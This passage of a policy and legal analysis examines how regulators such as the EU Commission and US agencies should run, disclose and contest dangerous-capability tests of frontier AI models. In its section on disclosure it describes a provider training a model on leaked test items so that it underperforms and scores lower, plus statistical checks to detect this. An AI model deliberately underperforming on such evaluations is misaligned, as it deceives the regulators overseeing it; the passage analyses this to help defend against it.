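The Commission checks whether experts are independent of providers, but it chooses them itself and can decide whether to use them again. CCIA Europe wanted experts to be independent of the Commission too. The final text does a little to address this by including earlier Commission appointments in the independence check. Most American designs let the developer choose the experts.

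The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation. These are developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would assess whether the developer's risk management was adequate and report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time.

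An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers after examining their methods, staff and independence from the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. The bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so losing the licence is the main penalty they face.

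A separate provision requires an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. It covers smaller firms too, starting at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The developer can pay the auditor but can't tie the payment to the results.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay registered evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill weaker than FRONTIER overall but preferred its provisions on auditors. Those provisions specify that auditors work on a continuing basis and give them better access to information.

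| Design | Picks the evaluator | Pays | Can remove the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Implementing Regulation | Commission | No express rule; presumably the Commission | Commission |
| FRONTIER Act: verifier | Developer, from licensed organisations | No express rule; presumably the developer | Under Secretary, by revoking the licence; no ban on the developer switching |
| FRONTIER Act: annual auditor | Developer | Developer, regardless of results | No express rule; presumably the developer |
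| Anthropic's draft bill | Presumably the developer, from registered evaluators | Developer may pay, regardless of results | Unclear from press reports |

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and leading developers agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to use outside auditors. Under both arrangements, companies seem likely to choose, pay and be able to replace their auditors, much as in ordinary commercial auditing. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no regulator a legal right to reject a company's choice. The Illinois audits may never begin because of FRONTIER's ban on separate state auditing rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the ban's targets.

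Supporters of private verification argue that it brings in people the government can't hire. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* emphasises the expertise and capacity of private specialists. Fathom, which promotes this model of regulation, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. But they would compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer the verifier that finds the fewest problems.

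*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

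FRONTIER includes one of these features, since the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Congress could add the others by making developers pay into a fund and letting the Under Secretary assign the verifiers. But with only a handful of qualified organisations, random assignment might mean choosing between two or three.

A judge can also consider the evaluator's incentives when weighing a report. If a verifier whom the developer chose and paid finds the developer's safeguards inadequate, that finding deserves more weight than a favourable one because it goes against the verifier's commercial interest. Similarly, if the Commission's experts clear a model, the provider can argue that their report deserves extra weight because its opponent selected them.

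### Who should rule on objections to the test

Suppose the Commission claims that a model breaks into the mock company network in more than 25 per cent of attempts, based on 12 successes in 40 attempts. The provider objects that in three of those successes the model found the file's contents in a log that the testers had left behind. If the provider is right, only nine of the 40 attempts count as successes, or 22.5 per cent, and the claim fails.

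The official who built the network is poorly placed to rule on this objection alone, because accepting it would mean admitting a mistake and perhaps losing months of work. Even a scrupulous official may read an ambiguous transcript in the way that saves the case. The official may also rely on a memory of having checked the log, and the provider has no chance to question that memory.

American law separates investigating from deciding in formal adjudication, a trial-like procedure inside a government agency, usually before an administrative law judge. Under 5 U.S.C. 554(d), an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case cannot help decide it or a factually related case, or advise on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The judge cannot work under the investigators' supervision or consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. The tester can still explain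 how the network worked, but only as a witness whom the provider can question.

The rule applies only where a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing, and it exempts the agency's heads, who can approve an investigation and later decide the case. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that combining investigation and decision in one body does not by itself violate due process. The FRONTIER bill might not trigger the rule, because it offers developers a hearing on emergency orders but does not use the words "on the record". The Secretary of Commerce would both issue the orders and choose the hearing officer.

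Anthropic's draft separates the functions more clearly. An outside evaluator would test the model, the Commerce Department would ask for an order, and a federal judge would decide whether to issue it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says an independent evaluator's assessment is meant to support the Department's request.

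The EU procedure has no equivalent of section 554(d). When the Commission appoints an outside expert, the official who decides is at least not the person who ran the test. When the AI Office does its own testing, nothing in the Implementing Regulation stops the same official from running the test, assessing the provider's reply and drafting the decision. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but the final text provides neither. A hearing officer would not have fully solved the problem, because in competition cases the officer protects the parties' procedural rights and does not decide whether the evidence is sound. The general duty of impartiality that decided *August Wolff* still applies, but it leaves the Commission to work out its own arrangements.

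The main argument against strict separation is that few people understand these tests. If five cases each needed six testers, ten of the AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff would be left, and assigning two separate reviewers to each case would take all ten. A reviewer might also need weeks to learn how a test worked, while the provider kept selling the model or replaced it. And a reviewer who knew much less than the tester might simply accept the tester's answers.

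These are good reasons not to set up a second testing team for every case, but an independent review can be much smaller. In the example, the reviewer would need to read three transcripts and the tester's written explanation, which might take a day. The Commission could assign the review to a panel member who had no part in the alert or the test, or borrow a specialist from a national institute. The reviewer would give written reasons for accepting or rejecting each objection, and the official deciding the case would have to explain any disagreement with the reviewer. In an emergency, the review could follow the order. The Commission has years to impose a fine, so lack of time is a poor reason to skip the review in those cases.

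## Disclosing methods and evidence to the firm

A provider needs more than a test result to contest that result. Suppose the European Commission's preliminary findings give only the model's 12 successes in 40 attempts on the mock company network. The provider cannot tell from that figure whether the model took shortcuts or the evaluator discarded failed runs, and it may have no logs of its own to check.

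But showing the provider everything could ruin the test for later use. Training on leaked test items usually raises a model's score, but a provider under investigation would want a lower one. Suppose a model can break into 30 per cent of small company networks, and the Commission plans to retest it on 40 mock networks, with one attempt at each. The provider has already seen 20 of them and has trained the model to refuse those tasks. The evaluator can expect about six successes, all on the other 20 networks, so the success rate falls to 15 per cent even though the model is just as useful to criminals attacking real companies.

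Some test items are also dangerous. A hacking task may depend on a software flaw that nobody has fixed, and the answer key to a biology test may contain instructions that a safe model should refuse to give. Each extra copy of this material increases the risk of theft.

### Who may see the file

Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation try to resolve this conflict for cases that may end in a fine. The provider can see the file only on request, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. Until then, it may be discussing the test with officials, or even offering binding commitments, without having read any of the transcripts.

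If the provider asks, it receives a copy of every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Its own engineers can read these copies.

Only the provider's external advisers can see the rest. The provider gives the Commission the names of a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may then read all the documents on the file without redactions. They must sign terms of disclosure that forbid them to reveal the contents to anyone who hasn't signed, including the provider that hired them. The Commission decides how long they have access and whether they read the documents electronically or at its premises. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

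An adviser who finds something the provider needs to see has one week from receiving access to ask for a non-confidential version or for more people to be allowed to sign the terms. The Commission can agree only in exceptional cases, when the extra access is "indispensable" to the provider's right to be heard.

The advisers' access has limits too. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if the harm to whoever submitted it would outweigh its importance to the defence. It can also give redacted copies instead of the full file to avoid disproportionate delay or paperwork. The advisers cannot see internal documents at all.

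Article 9 governs the redactions. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to mark the secrets in it, justify each claim of secrecy, produce a redacted version and briefly describe what was removed. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the supplier has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before releasing the information.

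CCIA Europe, a trade association, thought the draft of these rules would let too many people see source code and trade secrets. It wanted access on a need-to-know basis and more time to object when many documents were in dispute, but the final text kept the one-week limit. Its members could be on either side of this argument. If the Commission tested three companies' models for comparison, the company under investigation would want to see its two rivals' results, and the rivals would want to keep them confidential.

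These rules don't clearly cover a provider that faces a withdrawal order but no fine, because access under Article 8 depends on the preliminary findings that precede a fine. That provider would have to rely on the general right of access to one's file in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Losing the product could cost it far more than a fine, so an official would be wise to offer the same access in both cases.

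### Are the transcripts evidence?

The rule on internal documents could matter most to a provider. Article 8(5) excludes the "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission, the Scientific Panel and several other public bodies, but it does not define an internal document. If AI Office staff ran the 40 attempts on the Commission's computers, the Commission could argue that the transcripts and grading notes are internal. If that argument succeeded, not even the provider's outside experts would see them.

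EU competition practice supports the opposite view. In a 2005 notice on access to the file, the Commission explained that internal documents, such as drafts and memos between departments, are not evidence, so a company can defend itself without them. The same notice gives companies access to the results and methodology of a study commissioned for a case. By that reasoning, the transcripts cannot be internal, because the figure of 12 comes from them. The grader's score and reasons for each attempt are also part of the measurement. A colleague's memo about whether the case is strong enough to pursue is a better example of an internal document.

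The answer may also depend on who ran the test. Article 8(5) does not mention independent experts, so transcripts from an outside company that the Commission appointed should be accessible, although the Commission could reply that the company was working on its behalf. Transcripts from a Scientific Panel member are harder to classify, because Article 8(5) lists the panel but the member would be acting as an individual evaluator. It would be odd if a provider's right to see the same 40 transcripts depended on who employed the tester.

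Article 8(5) also lets the Commission disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement, but does not require it to disclose what might help the provider. Read literally, it would allow the Commission to release the transcripts of the 12 successes and withhold those of the 28 failures. A court would probably not accept that, but an official can avoid the argument by listing all 40 transcripts in the preliminary findings. The provider must then receive them, at least in redacted form, because they are documents "mentioned" in the findings.

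The exception for exceptional circumstances is poorly suited to dangerous test items, because it weighs the defence against harm to the party that submitted a document and does not mention harm to the public. An official who wants to protect the recipe in a biology test may therefore prefer to call it the Commission's own confidential information under Article 8(5), which requires no weighing. This would keep the recipe safe but prevent anyone on the provider's side from checking whether the answer key was right.

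### What courts have required

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged a scoring system the district used in deciding whom to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results with software that it kept as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw the code under a court order but could not reproduce the scores from the information teachers received. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, so the district did not correct mistakes promptly.

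The federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. If a secret method is incompatible with due process, the judge wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The parties settled before trial, so there was no final judgment, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The case concerned public employees' jobs, not a company's product. Its reasoning still fits AI evaluations well, because an evaluator can keep a test secret for research without a government basing an order on it.

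*Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) concerned a general rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on dust from new cement plants. The agency had relied partly on tests at existing plants, but it released the details of the tests only after it had issued the limits. An expert for the manufacturers then criticised the test methods, and the agency did not properly respond. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency". The court sent the matter back for the agency to answer the criticism, and upheld the limits two years later.

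The D.C. Circuit applied the principle to redactions in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The US communications regulator had relied on its staff's studies of radio interference but blacked out parts of them as internal material. The court ordered it to disclose those parts for comment, because an agency cannot rely on the helpful pages of a study and hide the others. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, objected that *Portland Cement* had no basis in the text of the law on rule-making. That objection would carry less weight in a case against a single firm, where the Constitution's guarantee of due process may also apply.

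That guarantee also applies in national security cases. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, close to a US Navy training site. A government committee that reviews foreign investment (CFIUS) restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had been able to submit information and answer questions, but it never saw the evidence against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require the government to disclose anything classified, and it did not decide whether the projects were a threat.

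Europe has a close parallel in *Commission v. UPS* (2019). The Commission had blocked a merger between the parcel companies UPS and TNT, relying partly on a statistical model that predicted the effect on prices. It had discussed an earlier version of the model with UPS but changed it before the decision without telling the company. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the decision. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better, not that the outcome would have been different. An official who changes the scoring rule after sending preliminary findings should therefore expect to have to show the provider the new version.

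### The classified American tests

US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several departments to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached it. Officials are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order creates no enforceable rights. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without seeing the tasks, the score or the threshold.

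The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing, so calling a model "covered" is not in itself a binding decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

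Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Like the carmakers in *Chrysler*, a developer cannot test its product in advance to find out how the government will classify it.

Officials also stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from June, attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction was meant to apply while the government implemented the executive order, and CAISI continued to test models internally. Five months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the unit,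 now renamed and abbreviated CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing. Members of Congress had asked in August why it was not publishing.

The security argument is strongest for the test tasks. They may contain unfixed flaws or reveal methods that American agencies use, and an attacker could use a detailed score to choose which model to steal. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests may contain classified information. A columnist in Semafor's *View* writes that an early look at new models could help the government with both cyberattack and defence, and that it would want to keep what it learns private, but concedes that nobody accepts secret tests for medicines or cars.

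Critics with different politics object. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, said that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. The secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose, because firms outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports.

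*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This is the better position because a definition of "state-of-the-art" would not help anyone break into a network, and a developer can't argue that its model falls outside a category without knowing how that category is defined.

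Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its participants, the terms of participation and the criteria for access to models, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It cites a White House official who reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but added that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

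The government released some records early in the case. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, counted 132 pages but thought they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 remaining records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, confidential business information and, for some records, the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.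 Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The official's remark in August may hurt the government's case, because the national security exemption it now relies on to withhold the framework applies only to properly classified information. The suit concerns the public's access to government records, though, so even if Protect Democracy wins, a firm that wanted to contest an order against its own model would still rely on *Ralls*. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June without publicly explaining why, *Ralls* would have helped the company more than this suit could.

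The right to unclassified evidence in *Ralls* may give a firm very little if the evidence against its model comes entirely from a classified benchmark. Another federal appeals court went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a case about a charity that the government had linked to terrorism. It held that the Treasury should have tried to provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost on that point because the court thought the disclosure would not have changed the result.

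### Showing enough for a fair answer

An authority can usually disclose its method in full without revealing the test items. The provider should receive the exact claim, the scoring and exclusion rules, the test configuration and the specification for the mock networks. The provider can then build its own networks and run a fresh test. A few sample items would show what the specification means in practice. Someone outside the testing team should choose them at random, so that the authority can't show only its best items.

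However, samples are a poor way to find faults. Suppose the test used 40 networks and the testers left the file's contents in a log on three of them. A random sample of five networks would miss all three about two-thirds of the time. Therefore, someone on the provider's side has to see every item the case relies on.

The outside technical experts in Article 8 can do this. The Commission already runs "data rooms" in merger cases, where a company's outside economists check confidential data and calculations at the Commission's premises. An AI version would have to include the mock networks and the test software as well as the transcripts, because the experts may want to repeat an attempt. Items that could help someone build a weapon would stay in the room. In an American security case, experts with clearance could do the same.

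A serious weakness of this arrangement is that the provider's engineers, who know the model best, can't be told what the experts have seen. The terms of disclosure could let the experts pass on findings in an agreed form, such as "in attempt 17, the model read the target file's contents from a log", without describing the network. The one-week limit on requests is also a problem in large cases. If a test produced 400 transcripts and each took half an hour to read, one expert would need five working weeks. The Commission could help by giving the provider a short, non-confidential summary of every attempt at the start.

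For less dangerous items, the authority can give the provider everything, then retire the items and use new ones for any retest. The provider's engineers could then examine all 40 networks. If each replacement network takes a specialist a week to build, a single case would require 40 weeks of work, though software that generates variations on a template could reduce this. That much work is reasonable for evidence behind a large fine, but probably too much for a routine check. The retired networks could also serve as samples for the next provider. Retirement doesn't help with a recipe for a pathogen, which remains dangerous after the test.

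Article 8 forbids anyone to use documents from the file for purposes other than the case and related proceedings, which should rule out training a model on them. The authority can also look for signs of such training. In the earlier example, the model failed on all 20 networks that the provider had seen and broke into six of the 20 it had not. If the two sets were equally difficult, a gap that large in that direction would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The authority would still need to rule out innocent explanations, such as a general repair that happened to work better on the networks the provider had seen.

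The authority may refuse to show some items even to a cleared expert in a locked room. It can still use them to decide where to investigate, but the *Houston* judge's remedy suggests that the items should stay secret and the authority's decision should rest only on the other evidence.

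## Hearing the reply, retesting and giving reasons

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, a provider that has received the preliminary findings and seen the file can reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission must give it at least 21 days and may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. A provider that disputes the 12 successes in 40 attempts therefore has to decide quickly whether to reread the evidence, repeat the test or build a new one.

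### Three weeks and fifty pages

The draft allowed only 14 days to reply. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, and said this would match EU competition law. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004) does set a four-week minimum for replies in competition cases, though this can fall to one week when the Commission wants interim measures. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, has a 14-day minimum, according to *Countdown to Compliance* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

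According to the preamble to the Implementing Regulation, the limits are meant to reconcile efficient proceedings with the right to be heard. Providers replace their models every few months, and a company with a large legal team could use a generous timetable to keep a disputed model on sale. That is a good reason for speed when people are at risk, but a weak one in a case about past conduct, where the Commission has years to impose a fine.

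Article 13 allows extensions. The provider must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the delay would harm the case. When the Commission proposed similar wording for the Digital Markets Act, Chillin'Competition (2022), a blog on EU competition law, raised the question of who inside the Commission would decide. The AI rules don't specify this either, so the request will presumably go to the team whose case it would delay. A request with a dated work plan for a specific test will be harder to refuse than one that complains generally about complexity.

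These periods apply only before a fine. A provider facing a withdrawal order has to rely on Article 94 of the AI Act, which borrows a rule from EU product law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). That rule, in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), guarantees at least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases. The provider could therefore have a week less to defend its product than to contest a fine. Both periods are minimums, and the Commission can allow 21 days or more in either case.

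The 50-page limit is less severe than it sounds, because the Annex permits 4,700 characters per page, enough for nearly 40,000 words in total. Truth on the Market's *Fixing the Procedural Infirmities in the DMA's Draft Implementing Regulation* (2023) objected to the same limit in the platform rules because it bound companies but not the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) lets the Commission waive the limit in cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, if a company shows that it cannot deal with complex issues in the space. CCIA Europe asked for a similar waiver in the AI rules, but the final text has none.

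Annexes don't count towards the 50-page limit if they are "purely evidential and instrumental" and proportionate in length. Transcripts clearly qualify. A statistician's reanalysis of the test is partly argument, so the provider should put the reasoning in the main document and the data and calculations in an annex. The Regulation also requires the reply to be complete and not misleading, so a provider that reran the test five times should submit all five results.

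### A procedure on paper

The Implementing Regulation leaves out the oral hearing and the independent hearing officer BSA had asked for. In competition cases, a company can demand a hearing in its written reply. A Hearing Officer conducts it "in full independence" and may let the company and the Commission's investigators question each other. According to the European Commission's *Hearing Officers*, two officials hold this post, outside the competition department, and can also review a refusal to extend a deadline.

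Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007* (2007), a drug company facing an EU fine over its marketing authorisation can ask for an oral hearing, as companies can in competition cases. The AI rules instead resemble those for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which give no right to an oral hearing, as the law firm Linklaters notes in *Putting flesh on the DMA's bones*. Pantelidis (2025), in *Quality control in the DMA procedure*, warns that leaving out the Hearing Officer may increase the Commission's power over decisions, reduce public trust and lower the quality of the procedure.

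A hearing would be particularly useful for test evidence, because many disputes depend on small facts about what the testers did. The provider's expert could ask the testers how they cleared the logs between attempts and immediately ask a follow-up question, whereas the written procedure guarantees only one reply.

In competition cases, however, the Hearing Officer does not write the decision. In its *Response to the European Commission public consultation* on competition procedure, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) wants companies to argue their case before the officials who will draft it. The two sides could cross-examine each other and question experts. The ICC represents businesses, which often benefit from extra procedure, but its proposal would suit model evaluations well. Nothing in the Implementing Regulation stops the Commission from voluntarily holding a recorded meeting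 of this kind.

### What a provider can do in 21 days

Three weeks contain 15 working days. Suppose the provider's outside experts need five days to get access to the file, and its lawyers need the last three to finish the reply. That leaves seven days for technical work.

| Check | Work involved | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the 40 transcripts | Two experts each read all 40, at half an hour each, and compare their scores | 3 to 4 |
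| Rerun 40 attempts on the same network | Two days to set up, one to run and three to grade | 6 |
| Run a new test: 400 attempts on 40 new networks | Ten specialists build the networks in four weeks, and five experts grade the transcripts in another | More than 25 |

The provider would have ample time to rescore the transcripts, and just enough to finish a rerun if the Commission lent it the network and the old model snapshot still existed. It would not have time to build a new test. CCIA Europe's four-week minimum would leave 12 days for technical work, which is still too few, but two months would be enough.

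A provider can start its own tests before it receives the preliminary findings. The Commission must give its purpose and reasons when it requests access to the model, so a careful provider would start then. But the provider would have to guess the tasks and scoring rules, and might spend two months preparing an answer to a different test from the one the Commission uses.

### A second specimen

The Regulation gives the provider no right to a retest, but anti-doping rules in sport offer a model for one. An athlete divides a urine sample between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in bottle A, the athlete can have bottle B tested and can attend its opening. If the second analysis does not confirm the first, the A result cannot prove that the substance was present.

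For an AI model, the evaluator could preserve the snapshot and build 80 mock networks to the same specification. It would choose 40 at random for the first test and seal the rest. An outside body would hold hashes of the snapshot and the sealed networks. If the provider asked for a retest, a second laboratory would open the sealed networks and follow the same written procedure while the provider's outside expert watched. The Commission could offer this under its existing powers, since it can appoint another expert and extend the deadline while the retest runs. The main drawback would be having to build twice as many networks, though the Commission could use the sealed ones in a later case if nobody asked for a retest.

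Retesting a language model differs from retesting a doping sample in several ways. The two bottles contain the same urine, so if the results disagree, something has probably gone wrong. Two sound tests of a language model will usually disagree a little, because its behaviour varies by chance. The athlete also doesn't keep bottle B, whereas a provider may hold the only copy of its model. And a retest in which the model fails to break into a network does not refute a claim that it can sometimes do so.

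A urine sample also runs out, but either side can rerun a model until it gets a result it likes, then report only that result. Suppose an authority can issue an order only if a model's success rate is above 20 per cent, and the true rate is exactly 20 per cent. If the authority ran five tests of 40 independent attempts each, it would have a 37 per cent chance of getting 12 or more successes in at least one. If the true rate were 30 per cent, a provider that ran five such tests would have a 44 per cent chance of getting eight or fewer successes in at least one.

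The authority should therefore say before the first test how it will treat conflicting results. For a fine, the rule could be:

1. The provider may have one retest, of the same size as the first test, and every valid attempt in both tests counts.
2. If the results differ by more than chance would produce in one case out of 100, the authority makes no finding until it has explained the difference. If it can't, it drops the claim.
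3. Otherwise, the authority combines the results. The claim stands only if the whole 95 per cent range is above the threshold.

Suppose the first test consisted of 400 attempts on 40 networks, of which 120 (30 per cent) succeeded. If attempts on the same network have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the two success rates can differ by about 13 percentage points before the second part of the rule applies.

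| Retest | Combined result | 95 per cent range | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of 400 (24%) | 27% | 22–32% | The claim stands |
| 72 of 400 (18%) | 24% | 19–29% | The authority has not proved the claim |
| 48 of 400 (12%) | Not combined | None | No finding until the authority explains the difference |

Suppose the first test finds a success rate of 30 per cent. If that is the model's true rate, the provider has less than a 1 per cent chance of defeating the claim through a lucky retest. If the true rate is 20 per cent and the first result was a fluke, the provider would defeat the claim only about half the time, because the first result still counts. Applying the same standard to the retest alone would raise that to about 98 per cent, but a provider whose model has a true rate of 30 per cent would then also defeat the claim about a quarter of the time.

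Combining the results is the better compromise, partly because it removes much of the incentive to request a retest in the hope of getting lucky. For a milder order, such as a requirement to add a filter, the authority could accept weaker proof. If the law required only that the true rate was more likely than not above 20 per cent, a combined rate of 24 per cent would be enough.

### When the model changes during the case

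Suppose the provider strengthens its filter in the second week of the reply period. The evaluator repeats the test on the new customer version, using networks the provider has not seen, and the model fails all 40 times. The provider will say the case is over.

A provider that has repaired its model has a good defence against an order but not against a fine. A fine concerns past conduct, so the Commission needs the old snapshot of the model and dated records of what the provider knew, and the repair changes neither. The repair may end the infringement, however, and the European Commission's *Article 101* makes duration a factor in setting the fine.

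An order to reduce a present risk needs evidence about the version now on sale. After no successes in 40 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent, well below the 20 per cent threshold. The Commission would have no good reason to demand a filter the provider has already installed. If its concern was that thieves might steal the weights and run the model without a filter, installing one would not reduce that risk.

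The old snapshot may have to be kept for ten years, plus any time the case spends in court, because investigative steps restart the five-year limitation period. Under Article 10, even an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period. CCIA Europe wanted such steps to pause it instead.

Yet the Implementing Regulation does not require anyone to keep the snapshot. The Digital Services Act rules allow the Commission to order platforms to retain documents, but the AI rules contain no similar power. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to keep their reports on serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but a retest requires the model itself. The Commission can set conditions when it requests access, so an official should require that the snapshot be preserved and specify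 the version, settings and filters. The provider might argue that the condition ends when the access does. Placing an encrypted copy with an outside body at the start would avoid that dispute.

An official should be careful about treating a repair as an admission. American courts generally do not allow a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because people might otherwise leave dangerous things unrepaired. The Implementing Regulation has no such rule, but if officials treated every improved filter as evidence against its provider, lawyers would advise providers to delay improvements until the case was over.

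Frequent changes could also delay a decision indefinitely. A test of the new version is new evidence, and the provider must be able to answer it. If every change led to another 21-day reply period, three changes would add at least nine weeks. The Commission can avoid this by using the old snapshot for the case about past conduct and testing the current version separately, on a date it announces in advance. Any order should cover later versions too, because otherwise the provider could remove the new filter in its next update without breaching the order.

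### Binding commitments

The provider can also offer a binding commitment to keep the repair in place. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the provider of a systemic-risk model makes this offer during a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may start before requesting a measure. A provider that waits until the Commission has requested a withdrawal may be too late to make the offer.

The commitment "We will improve our safeguards" would be useless because nobody could tell when the provider had broken it. A better commitment would require every model update, before its release to customers, to block at least 990 of 1,000 hacking requests that an independent tester chooses from a secret set. It would also set out the consequences of failing. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of such requests on average would fail this test about 42 per cent of the time, so the provider should either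 build a better filter or negotiate a larger allowance for misses.

Commitments save both sides time, and the provider avoids an official finding that it broke the law. The drawback for the public is that no court is likely to examine the test, and other providers don't learn whether the conduct was unlawful.

It is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider simply for breaking a commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider could reply that it had offered the measure and nobody had requested it. It would be safer for the Commission to reopen the case and request the same measure, since ignoring that request can clearly lead to a fine. The Commission also takes earlier commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

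Under Article 6, the Commission must close fine proceedings by a decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. It can reopen them if the provider breaks a commitment, if measures prove ineffective, if the closing decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. This list is not exhaustive. PPC Land reported that the draft allowed reopening "at any time". The final text drops those words but sets no deadline. CCIA Europe had wanted reopening only for significant new evidence. The provider should ask the Commission to name the tested version and its results in the closing decision, so that both sides can later tell whether the risk has changed.

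### What the reasons should contain

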